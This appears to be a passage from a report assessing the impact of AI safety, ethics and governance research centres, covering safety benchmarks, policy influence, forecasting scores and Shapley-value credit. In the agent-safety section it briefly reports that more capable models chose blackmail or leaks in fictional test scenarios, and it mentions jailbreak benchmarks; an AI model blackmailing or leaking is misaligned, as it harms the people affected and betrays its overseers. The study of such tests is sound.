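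Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of learning from human preferences in 2017. They cited the CHAI paper and noted that their method could be seen as a special case of its framework, in which the person can only state preferences. The citation does not establish that they needed CHAI's idea, and they built mainly on older research into learning from ratings and rankings. OpenAI later used the approach for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

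The usual method also lacks the feature that matters most in the attic example, a built-in reason for the language model to ask for guidance when the reward model's scores might be wrong. Training generally aims to maximise those scores. None of the best-known published methods for training language models solves an assistance game in the full sense.

CHAI was still working on that problem in 2025, when Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft even though it did not know the design beforehand. Assistance games were also one of 15 suggested poster topics at CHAI's June 2026 workshop. The use of assistance games in released systems has yet to be shown.

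StrongREJECT, a more modest piece of work, has a clearer record of adoption. This 2024 test, by a team that included several CHAI researchers, measures whether a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards) yields usable harmful answers. OpenAI reported its o1 model's results on the test when it released the model that year, but published results don't show whether the company changed the model in response.

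### Whether safety tests measure safety

Researchers need a safety test to show that a method made a model safer, but many such tests partly measure something else. Ren and colleagues examined whether models score better on safety tests because they are more capable. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the single pattern that explained most of the variation (about 71%). They then compared how the models ranked on that score with how they ranked on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order.

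| Test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Sound everyday moral judgement | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
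| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Around half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting general improvements as safety progress. A company could do this by training a larger model and reporting its higher TruthfulQA score. The negative correlations show that greater capability can also make some problems worse.

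These correlations describe a particular set of models. More capable models also tend to be newer, and their developers may have put more safety work into them. If every company adopted a successful safety method as its models grew, scores on the relevant test would rise with capability, and the test would appear to measure capability even though the method had caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues, who did not treat this as a failure, argued that researchers should then move on to problems that larger models will not solve.

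Researchers can also legitimately use a test that tracks capability if they hold the model constant. The question set GPQA correlates 77.7% with capability, but researchers can still use it to test whether a weaker supervisor can get reliable answers from a particular model. Ren and colleagues accept the principle of holding the model constant but doubt that people will keep to it once a test becomes popular.

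In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 tests, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. Tests that claimed to measure the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. Some tests of ethics and bias agreed more closely with capability tests than with each other. Tests that used one language model to grade the answers of others tended to agree, whatever they claimed to measure. Weak agreement doesn't prove that a safety test is bad, since a word like "bias" covers several different problems.

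AI agents, which act through software tools, raise further difficulties. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One test, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its headline score is

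F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

This beat five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

AgentHarm, another of the tests, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails is scored as safe, just like one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores for scientific knowledge, had the highest safety score of 18 models. Wang and colleagues found no consistent link between capability and safety. Among 21 models, the more capable ones chose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios more often (capability and safety correlated at −0.44), but the correlation weakened to −0.16 when they extended the comparison to 40 models.

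Many test designers publish no evidence that they have checked for such problems. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 53.4% of 445 benchmarks came with any evidence that they measured what their designers claimed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, 2026) provides a checklist for designing better benchmarks.

### Credit for a better score

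A paper should get credit only for the part of a safety gain that general capability doesn't explain. Suppose that, across many models, safety scores rise by 0.8 points for each point of capability. A new training method raises a model's capability by 5 points and its safety score by 6. The trend accounts for 5 × 0.8 = 4 of the safety points, leaving 2 that might be a separate gain in safety. The best evidence would compare two copies of one model, one trained with the method and one without, and report capability for both.

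*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than growth in capability would predict.

Training on human feedback made chatbots more useful and easier to sell, as well as easier to direct. Scores on MT-Bench, which measures how well answers match human preferences, also closely track capability. So even if a reviewer gave CHAI's work on assistance games a large share of the credit for this training, they would still have to decide how much of the benefit was safety.

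It has less bearing on MIRI, whose theorems are not about test scores. Ren and colleagues went further and called alignment theory a counterproductive guide for safety research on machine learning. Their data support a narrower conclusion, that plausible arguments are a poor way to predict which tests will correlate with capability. Those correlations cannot show whether a theorem about logical uncertainty is useless.

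CFI's research on measurement provides a direct comparison. In 2023 Ryan Burnell, CFI's José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed language models' results across many tasks and found that BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, behaved more like a reasoning test. One BBQ question says that Maria and John went to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get it wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues tested the 2023 finding on different models and confirmed it for BBQ's accuracy score.

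This result from a Cambridge centre has therefore been replicated, which cannot be said of MIRI's unpublished programme. It is not clear that the result has changed company practice, since BBQ accuracy is still often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

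## What ethics, governance and foresight work achieved

Nobody can test a policy paper's effect by rerunning the making of a law without it, as an engineer can test a safety method by training one model with it and another without. Evidence about ethics, governance and foresight work therefore comes mostly from what other people wrote down or remember. Some of it is good, but much of it shows only that the researchers were active.

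### Citations and consultations

Overton, a commercial database, collects documents from the websites of governments, international bodies and think tanks and counts how many cite a given paper or institution. It counts a think tank's pamphlet the same as a government white paper, so institutes that cite each other can raise each other's totals. A footnote may also support only a definition. Cambridge's evidence for one much-cited CSER product, the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, includes footnote 9 of a House of Lords report. A simple count would give that footnote the same weight as a chapter built on the research. The count also misses advice that officials hear in private, because it leaves no citation.

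Consultation responses are easier to produce than citations. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues explained to a parliamentary committee how CSER defines extreme risks. The reference number suggests that dozens of other people also submitted evidence. Anyone may send written evidence to a British select committee, so a submission shows little beyond the sender's effort. An invitation to speak shows more, because the committee chooses whom to invite.

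In 2019, CSER told its management board that a United Nations panel on digital cooperation had picked advice from CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as one of five submissions, out of more than 150, to highlight at an online meeting. CSER also told the board that its response to the European Union's draft ethics guidelines for AI had "helped influence" the final version, "affecting behaviour across Europe".

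A reviewer could check the first half of that claim by comparing the draft, CSER's response and the final text. If a sentence appears in the response and the final text but not in the draft, and no other respondent asked for it, CSER probably had some effect. Checking the second half would require evidence from companies. CSER offered neither the comparison nor the company evidence.

### Case studies for the Research Excellence Framework

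The UK's funding bodies use the Research Excellence Framework (REF) to grade university research and decide how to share out part of the public money for it. In 2021, impact outside academia made up 25% of the result. Universities submitted short case studies, each with a list of research, a description of its effects and about ten corroborating sources. Panels awarded up to four stars for reach (how many people benefited and how varied they were) and significance (how much difference the work made to them). The REF publishes grades for a whole subject at a university, not for each case study.

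The University of Cambridge's strongest evidence of CSER's influence is a statement by the coordinator of the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations that the group would not exist without CSER's research. Such direct statements about what would have happened otherwise are rare and useful, but this one has little to do with AI. The coordinator was also not fully independent, because CSER had hosted the group's secretariat in the group's first year. On AI, the university claimed "a significant influence" on the European Commission's white paper, through two written submissions and discussions with the Commission's expert group. The evidence it listed was a copy of CSER's advice, which shows that CSER sent the advice but not that it influenced the white paper.

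CFI's case is better documented. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight* states in its summary that CFI's research "led to" the inclusion of AI governance in the remit of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that the British government set up in 2018. It makes a weaker claim further down, where it describes CFI as "partly responsible" for the remit and as one of many organisations that lobbied for such a body.

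The smaller claim has decent support. In 2016 a House of Commons committee agreed with Huw Price's suggestion of a governance body. Cora Govett, a deputy director in the department responsible for the new body, wrote that CFI's Stephen Cave "heavily shaped" its early programme of work. Govett was in a position to know, but did not say whether the remit would have been narrower without CFI. The government renamed the body the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024.

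Tim Gardam, chief executive of the Nuffield Foundation, gave similar support to a claim about the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI and began with £5 million for five years. He wrote that the institute's mission statement and strategy reflect CFI's conclusions. The link is credible because Nuffield had paid for the CFI project to inform the institute's early thinking, and it also counts as an outcome under the definitions used for technical work.

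A third claim, that CFI influenced OpenAI's charter, is much weaker. In February 2018 CFI hosted a workshop that included people from OpenAI. That April OpenAI published a charter that stressed the importance of avoiding competitive races to build AI, a concern CFI researchers had raised at the workshop and in a paper. The university's evidence is the charter itself. But Nick Bostrom and others had been writing about such races for years, so OpenAI's staff could have come across the idea in many places.

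These documents are distorted mainly because a university chooses which successes to enter and which witnesses to ask, and doesn't have to list the advice that ministers ignored. Dividing them by subject causes a second problem. Cambridge entered both case studies under philosophy, so it credited all of CSER's selected impact to research by philosophers, although one of the main examples is the economist Partha Dasgupta's work on climate change with the Vatican. A reader who took the case study as a full account of CSER's influence would probably underestimate what its lawyers and scientists did.

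The next exercise, REF 2029, keeps the weight of engagement and impact at 25%. It drops the rule that the underlying research must merit at least two stars for quality, so a centre could claim credit for a useful briefing based on modest research. Universities will still choose which of their successes to submit.

### Testing a claim of influence

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed contribution analysis for programmes that nobody can test with a controlled comparison. An evaluator sets out the steps by which the work is claimed to have led to the result, lists rival explanations for each step, gathers evidence and revises the account. Using this evidence, the evaluator judges whether the work contributed, usually without estimating how much.

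Process tracing, which comes from political science, supplies a way to weigh each piece of evidence. The evaluator asks how likely it would be if the claim were true, and how likely if the claim were false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a paper helped to bring about a new agency. The agency resembles the one the paper proposed. The reviewer considers this 90% likely if the paper mattered and 60% likely if it did not, since other people had similar ideas. The odds therefore rise by half, and the chance goes up to 27%. Then the reviewer finds that the agency's founding document does not cite the paper. Officials seldom cite their sources, so this might be 60% likely if the paper mattered and 90% likely if it did not. The two findings cancel out, and the chance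 returns to 20%.

A private memo in which the agency's designer credits the paper would be stronger evidence. The chance of finding one might be only 20% even if the paper mattered, because most people don't write such things down. But if the chance were just 1% otherwise, finding one would multiply the odds that the paper mattered by 20, raising the probability from 20% to 83%. Evaluators should look for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, even when they will often fail to find it.

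### The 2021 proposal that governments monitor AI

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Jess Whittlestone was then at CSER, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They argued that facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments off guard because officials lacked regular, detailed information. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems for bias in 2019. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to collect such results continuously, along with data on research trends, benchmark scores and the computing power that developers use.

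The UK government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, gave it £100 million, and that November turned it into the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests AI. According to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI.

A supporter of CSER who claimed some credit for this would have to argue that advisers or officials learned of the proposal, that it made them more willing to create a technical body inside government, that this body gained access to models, and that its tests led companies to make their systems safer.

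The body does resemble the proposal, up to a point.

| Feature | Proposal of 2021 | UK institute at its founding |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Early warning and better-informed policy | Early warning and better-informed policy |
| Staff | Technical experts inside government, with some outside help | Technical experts inside government, with some outside help |
| Subjects | Bias, robustness, research trends, adoption of AI, computing power | Misuse, harm to society, security, loss of control |
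| Access to systems | What an ordinary customer can get | Early access to companies' newest models |

The last row matters most. Whittlestone and Clark wrote in a footnote that they were not advocating privileged access to companies' property. The AI Safety Institute depends on such access, and by early 2024 it reported that it had begun to test models before release. Whittlestone's views had moved in the same direction. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, which Whittlestone wrote with Mulani, called for leading AI companies to share information with the government. The institute therefore looks more like this later proposal than the 2021 one by Whittlestone and Clark.

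The institute's founding paper does not cite Whittlestone and Clark, but it names the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the bodies whose work on social harm the institute would build on. CFI had advised both bodies, so it has a weak, indirect link of its own to the new institute.

The best-supported part of the case is that at least one of the taskforce's designers knew the proposal well. Whittlestone and Clark thanked Matt Clifford, a British entrepreneur, for his comments on their drafts, and Clifford interviewed them about the finished paper. According to the news magazine TIME, he helped design the taskforce in spring 2023. He later became vice-chair of the institute's advisory board.

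Other links came too late to explain the taskforce's creation. *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023) urged it to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, and Clark thanked Whittlestone for feedback. The taskforce had a leader and a budget by then, so the essay could only have affected its later work. Whittlestone had moved to a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. She and CSER's Shahar Avin helped to write a briefing on AI risk for the government (Janjeva, Mulani et al., 2023), published that August. TIME reported that Whittlestone was spending much of her time advising officials before that autumn's AI summit.

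The release of ChatGPT is the obvious rival explanation. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the institute's founding paper, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) gives a similar account. The national AI strategy of late 2021 left catastrophic risk to a section at the end, and in July 2022 the government still preferred to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". So for more than a year after the proposal appeared, policy hardly moved towards close scrutiny of advanced models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the government announced the taskforce five months later.

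Dates help in assessing the other rival explanations for the taskforce's creation. Billy Perrigo's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (TIME, 2025) describes a meeting in May 2023 at which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise early access to their models. The taskforce was already a month old, so the meeting explains the access but not the decision to create the taskforce. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed a public laboratory for AI safety that June, also too late to explain the taskforce but early enough to affect the institute. The British vaccine taskforce, which officials used as a model, existed early enough to explain the new body's form, but it can hardly explain the focus on AI.

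The timing suggests that ChatGPT was the trigger, but the 2021 paper could still have played a smaller part. Clifford may have had a worked-out idea ready when ministers wanted a response. The resemblance and personal involvement are consistent with this, but none of the evidence above would be surprising if the paper had played no part, so it doesn't demonstrate a causal role. An evaluator could learn much more by asking Clifford where the design came from.

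Similar bodies abroad add little evidence that the proposal had any influence. The United States, Singapore and Japan followed the British example, so their institutes are evidence of the proposal's influence only if it affected the British one. The American institute is also part of NIST, which was testing AI systems before Whittlestone and Clark wrote their proposal. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to demand information from companies, which goes much further than the proposal did.

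Even a proven link to the British institute would not show that this work had made AI models safer. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, but it often did not publish the results or reveal whether companies had acted on them. It has since become the AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office. In spring 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. That information is useful to a government, but it is much harder for outsiders to establish whether it has made any model safer.

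### Scoring foresight

Forecasts are the one kind of foresight work with a simple measure of accuracy, as long as the forecaster gives a probability. The Brier score is

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The evaluator averages the scores over many forecasts. A person who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by always answering 50%.

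Rare events make the score misleading. If something happens in 5% of years, a person who says 5% every year will average about 0.05, even if they can't tell a dangerous year from a safe one. The problem is worst for the disasters that CSER studies, such as human extinction. Nobody would survive to score a forecast of extinction, so a person who always gives it no chance will always have a perfect score. Forecasters should therefore compete on the same questions, including some about less extreme events that might come first.

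Scenario exercises and horizon scans often contain nothing that can be put into the formula. In a scenario exercise, participants act out a possible future, perhaps as the leaders of rival companies or governments. In a horizon scan, experts list developments that deserve attention. For example, the warning that "AI could change the balance between attack and defence" may be useful, but it has no date or probability, and no event would prove it wrong.

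By spring 2019, Avin had run more than a dozen exercises at CSER on possible futures for AI, with some participants from leading AI companies. CSER said the aim was to explore what might happen and to educate the participants. In 2026 one can confirm that the exercises took place, but CSER's report to its board contains no forecasts to score. The fair test would be whether participants later made better decisions. An evaluator could have asked them beforehand what they would do in a crisis, asked again six months afterwards, and put the same questions to similar people who had not taken part.

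Whittlestone and Clark came closer to a forecast, predicting what would happen "over the coming years" if governments did not adopt their proposal. Companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to release harmful systems, and would probably fund measurement schemes that suited them. Policymakers, caught unprepared, would make "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed" laws.

Parts of this look right. The British government acknowledged that ChatGPT had come as a surprise, and that most testing of advanced models happened inside the companies that built them. The rest is hard to judge, because people will disagree about which laws were uninformed. It is also unclear whether the condition holds. Britain adopted something like the proposal, yet in September 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* was still investigating how the government could monitor AI. *The Closing Window* (2026)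 still urges governments to track what AI can do and to make companies report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. On information-sharing it cites Haydn Belfield, co-author of CSER's paper on competition law.

Whittlestone and Clark could have made the prediction testable with a small change, such as giving a 70% chance that, by the end of 2023, a G7 government would state in an official paper that an AI release had taken it by surprise. On a generous reading, Donelan's foreword counts as such a statement, so their Brier score would have been (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

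### Changes that would count for ethics

Ethics research rarely aims to predict anything, so a reviewer has to look for changes in how products work, what buyers demand or what the law requires. Whittlestone and Clark describe a good example from outside Cambridge. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial analysis systems and found that their performance varied by gender and skin type. IBM acknowledged the study and updated its system to reduce the bias. Other people could then repeat the test to see how far the update had worked.

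CFI's evidence seldom reaches that standard. The university lists *The Whiteness of AI* among the research behind CFI's impact, but links none of the effects it describes to that paper. A result comparable to IBM's would be a company redesigning a robot or an assistant's voice and citing Cave and Dihal's argument as a reason. CFI's work on how people portray AI has a separate REF 2021 case study, *AI narratives*, which lists a £175,000 grant from DeepMind. The grant suggests that an AI company was interested in the subject, but research funding does not itself change a product.

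Evidence of an effect on procurement might be a hospital that refuses to buy diagnostic software unless the seller reports error rates for each ethnic group. CFI's closest example is an ethics framework for start-ups that Digital Catapult, a British innovation agency, launched in 2018. The university says CFI's researchers partly influenced the framework. The next step is to find out whether any start-up changed or abandoned a product after using it. For a law, the best evidence would be wording that legislators took from a submission, which a reviewer could look for in successive drafts.

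The clearest evidence from engineers in CFI's case study concerns a technical project, the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which AI agents faced tasks based on tests of animal intelligence. A Samsung engineer wrote that it would have been difficult to evaluate the company's motion-planning algorithms objectively without the contest. But better motion planning is mainly an advance in capability, so it is hard to count as a gain from ethics or governance.

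### What GovAI reported for 2025

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), now based in London, began as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and specialises in policy for advanced AI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its spending at $11.9 million, almost twice the 2024 figure. In one year, GovAI therefore spent about four-fifths of the $15 million that the Leverhulme Trust gave CFI for ten years. It ended the year with 40 full-time staff and listed 28 publications. Its spending per publication was $425,000, but the money also paid for training, and many of the papers were written mostly by people at other institutions. Clark had also warned in 2023 that "producing a lot of paper isn't that correlated to impact".

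GovAI's best evidence of influence is that Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A vice-chair has much more say over the final wording than someone who sends in comments, and MIRI's governance team took part in the same process only through the working groups. GovAI's researchers also gave AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set limits on acceptable risk. But GovAI did not identify a clause in the code or in any company's framework that would have been different without its staff.

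GovAI received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships and took 81 people, or 74 according to the director's letter in the same report. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. But GovAI accepts fewer than one applicant in 200, and people who pass such a selection would often find good jobs anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show how much the fellowship added.

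GovAI's foresight work is easier to check than CSER's scenario exercises. GovAI published a forecast of how many AI models will exceed certain levels of computing power by 2028, which anyone can compare with the outcome. In another project, experts estimated when language models would reach particular abilities relevant to biological weapons. Some abilities that they had not expected until after 2030 had already arrived, and it was useful for governments to learn that the experts were so wrong.

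Some numerical forecasts are hard to test. GovAI's Luca Righetti estimated that AI could raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1% if it enabled many more science graduates to produce a virus and plan an attack. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 98.5% at the lower rate and 90.4% at the higher one, so seeing none in a decade would do little to show which rate was right. The estimate is still useful because it states its assumptions, which other experts can dispute one at a time.

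GovAI's 2025 record is stronger evidence of current involvement in rule-making than anything in the two Cambridge case studies, which describe work up to about 2020. CFI has better evidence that its work made a difference, because Govett and Gardam said what they had used. The REF asks universities for sources that corroborate their claims, and accepts both documents and statements like these. GovAI could ask the European officials who worked with Anderljung for similar statements. The comparison would not be entirely independent, because CFI's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh sits on GovAI's board.

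## Crediting indirect and reputational effects

Much of what a research centre achieves shows up in other people's work. A former student may design a safety test at a company years later, or two groups that met at a workshop may write a paper that never mentions the centre that hosted it. Supporters of broad-mandate centres have good reason to want these effects counted. But claims about them are easy to make and hard to refute unless the reviewer decides in advance what would confirm them.

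### Four indirect routes

| Route | Something to observe | Comparison case | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a concern respectable | Officials or mainstream researchers raise it themselves | A similar concern that no centre promoted | Ten years or more |
| Training people | Jobs that former students hold | Applicants who narrowly missed a place | Two to five years |
| Bringing groups together | Joint projects by people who met at an event | People who accepted an invitation but could not attend | One to three years |
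| Attracting other funders | New money from a funder who cites the centre's work | The same funder's giving to similar subjects | One to four years |

The delays are estimates, but the history of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) shows roughly how long they can be. Its founder, Nick Bostrom, published an early paper on existential risk in 2002, three years before the institute opened. In 2021 the British prime minister quoted *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by FHI's Toby Ord, at the UN General Assembly. Funding came sooner. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's account, Sandberg (2024) reports that it rose substantially after the success of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

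Neither sequence proves that the earlier event caused the later one. AI improved a great deal between 2014 and 2018, and a funder worried by that progress might have looked for an institute like FHI even without the book.

One option for training is to ask people what helped them. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) covers people who were working, or interested in working, on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy asked them to choose up to four factors that had raised their expected impact above that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds. They gave 867 answers, and about 38% named a particular person, organisation, publication or forum. MIRI got half the credit for workshops that it ran with another group.

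The survey had no comparison group, because Open Philanthropy chose respondents it already expected to have a large impact. A programme that helped ten of them would have scored well even if it had driven a hundred other people out of the field.

Former students may also be replaceable. If three equally good candidates could fill a post, a course that trained the successful one made no difference to that post, because either of the others would have done the job as well. The course may still have made a difference if the unsuccessful candidates went on to do useful work elsewhere.

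### Sharing credit for a joint result

Process tracing can help establish that two organisations both contributed to a result, but not how much credit each deserves. If each claims full credit, a donor who adds up the claims will count the result twice. This could easily happen with the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. The Future of Humanity Institute listed it among its key papers in its closing statement, and Cambridge presents it as evidence of CSER's influence. Researchers at both centres worked on the report, so neither claim is false.

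Suppose that an alignment group working alone would reduce risk by 40 units, because a few companies would adopt its new method. A broad-mandate centre working alone would achieve nothing, since it would have no method to promote. Together they achieve 100, because the centre persuades regulators to require the method. The counterfactual value of each organisation is the joint result minus the result without it:

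- Alignment group: 100 − 0 = 100
- Centre: 100 − 40 = 60

These credits add up to 160, although risk fell by only 100. The last 60 units of the reduction required both organisations, so the calculation credits each with all 60.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages what each organisation adds over every order in which they could join:

| Order of joining | Added by the alignment group | Added by the centre |
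|---|---|---|
| Alignment group first | 40 | 60 |
| Centre first | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 70 | 30 |

Shapley values are the only way of dividing credit that has these four properties. The shares always add up to the joint result. Contributors who add the same amount in every combination get equal shares, and one who never adds anything gets nothing. A contributor's share of several results combined is the sum of its shares of each.

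Counterfactual values can also add up to less than the total value produced. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Either would have done it without the other, so the counterfactual value of each is zero, while the Shapley rule gives each half the credit. Similarly, if two centres could each have persuaded the regulators, the counterfactual value of each would be zero. The Shapley values would be 80 for the alignment group and 10 for each centre.

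Counterfactual value suits a donor's decision because the donor wants to know what will change. In the original example, a donor who values each unit at $100,000 could reasonably pay up to $6 million to keep the centre open, although its Shapley value is only 30 units. Saving the alignment group while the centre is safe would be worth up to $10 million. But if both would otherwise close, saving both is also worth only $10 million, so a donor who adds the two figures would overpay by up to $6 million.

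Sempere objects that donors who each maximise their own counterfactual value can do badly as a group. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. If both give to a project that needs $2,000, it produces 15 units of good. If they fund separate projects, each produces 10 units, for a total of 20. Each donor's counterfactual value is 15 for the shared project and 10 for a separate one, so both may choose the shared project and produce five fewer units. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the shared project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who maximise Shapley value would fund separate projects.

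That argument fails once one donor has irrevocably paid for half of the shared project. The second donor can now complete it and gain 15 units, or fund something else and gain 10. A donor who applied the Shapley rule but overlooked the payment would compare 7.5 with 10 and leave the project unfinished. If the calculation treats the payment as fixed, only one donor is still deciding, so the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value. Large funders watch each other and adjust their giving from year to year, so a donor can rarely treat everyone else's choices as fixed. When those choices are still open, the donors should compare joint plans directly.

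The Shapley value is better for a historical account, because the shares of credit for a result should add up to the whole. It also handles money that one funder attracts from another. Sempere imagines that the Against Malaria Foundation commits $1 million to bed nets and so attracts $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, which would otherwise have done half as much good with it. The counterfactual values are $1.2 million for the Against Malaria Foundation and $400,000 for the Gates Foundation, which add up to more than the $1.4 million spent. The Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000, which add up to $1.4 million. A centre that brings in a new funder should therefore get part of the credit for that funder's money, after a deduction for what the money would otherwise have done.

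The main objection to the Shapley value is that it depends on situations that never occurred. If the centre could have achieved 20 units alone instead of none, its share would rise from 30 to 40, but we cannot establish from archives what it could have done. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from 4 with two contributors to 1,024 with ten.

Shares also depend on how the historian groups the contributors. Sempere shows this with an invented vaccination campaign in which a charity spends $100,000 on reminders. The charity's cost per vaccination is $0.40 if the government counts as one contributor and $2.20 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. In the original example, suppose that persuading the regulators took both CSER and CFI. They get 30 units if they count as one Cambridge contributor, but 20 each, or 40 together, for the same work if they count as two. A historian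 should therefore state the grouping and check whether another reasonable one changes the ranking.

### From a theory of change to an estimate

A donor deciding what to fund next needs an estimate of future effects. A theory of change can provide one if someone assigns a number to each step. Sempere did this for GovAI in 2022, as a brief illustration in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. The model follows a single path, in which DeepMind builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people at most tasks) in Britain before 2030, and GovAI's influence makes a good outcome more likely.

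| Step | Single estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% |
| Built in Britain, if so | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| Built by DeepMind, if so | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Gain in the chance of a good outcome | 5 percentage points | 0.1 to 10 percentage points |

The single estimates multiply to

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 5 percentage points ≈ 0.16 percentage points

Sempere's post gives 0.081%, which is half of this. Sempere seems to have also multiplied by the post's 50% chance that AGI would go well without GovAI. But the 5-point gain is already measured from that starting level, as a rise from 50% to 55%.

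The post gives 0.52% for the version with ranges. Each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, and low values within it are more likely than high ones. The four averages are then about 9%, 25%, 89% and 2.6 percentage points, which multiply to about 0.052%. The published figure is ten times as high, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. Later, the post gives the figure as 0.72%.

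The ranges gave a result about six times as high as the single estimates. Sempere found this unsurprising, since quick models of this kind often vary by a factor of ten. With two small arithmetic errors corrected, the ranges give a result only about a third as high as the single estimates, mostly because the average gain is 2.6 points instead of 5. The errors are fairly easy to find because Sempere wrote down every input, which is an advantage over an unexplained judgement.

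The possible results behind the corrected average also vary widely. Half are below about 0.011%, and the middle 90% run from roughly 0.0006% to 0.2%. A few combinations in which every factor favours GovAI account for most of the average.

Sempere valued the result using another writer's estimate that reducing existential risk by 0.01% is worth $100 million to $1 billion. GovAI's work would be worth $7.2 billion to $72 billion at 0.72%, and $520 million to $5.2 billion at 0.052%. Both ranges are far above the $11.9 million GovAI spent in 2025, so the arithmetic errors don't change the conclusion that GovAI was an excellent opportunity.

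Changing the assumed gain of 5 points could change the result. Sempere based that figure mostly on the fact that Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, had taken a senior strategy and governance post at DeepMind. If GovAI's influence there was worth 0.01 points, the same method values its work at about $3 million to $32 million, which might not cover a single year's spending. Dafoe's appointment does little to show which figure is closer to the truth. The model also leaves out the people GovAI trains and its influence on governments and other companies. The 12% is a judgement from 2022, and someone repeating the exercise in late 2026 would need to allow for much faster progress in AI.

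Comparisons between organisations can be more reliable than these absolute figures. If two organisations both work by influencing DeepMind, the first three probabilities are the same for both and cancel out. An organisation that adds 5 points has 2.5 times the effect of one that adds 2, whatever the chance of AGI before 2030. The probabilities don't cancel when the organisations work through different paths, as in a comparison of GovAI with MIRI's campaign for an international halt.

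### Negative effects

Indirect work can also do harm, and both rules for sharing credit can assign it a negative value. If the centre's involvement had cut the joint result from 40 to 30, its counterfactual value would be −10 and its Shapley value −5.

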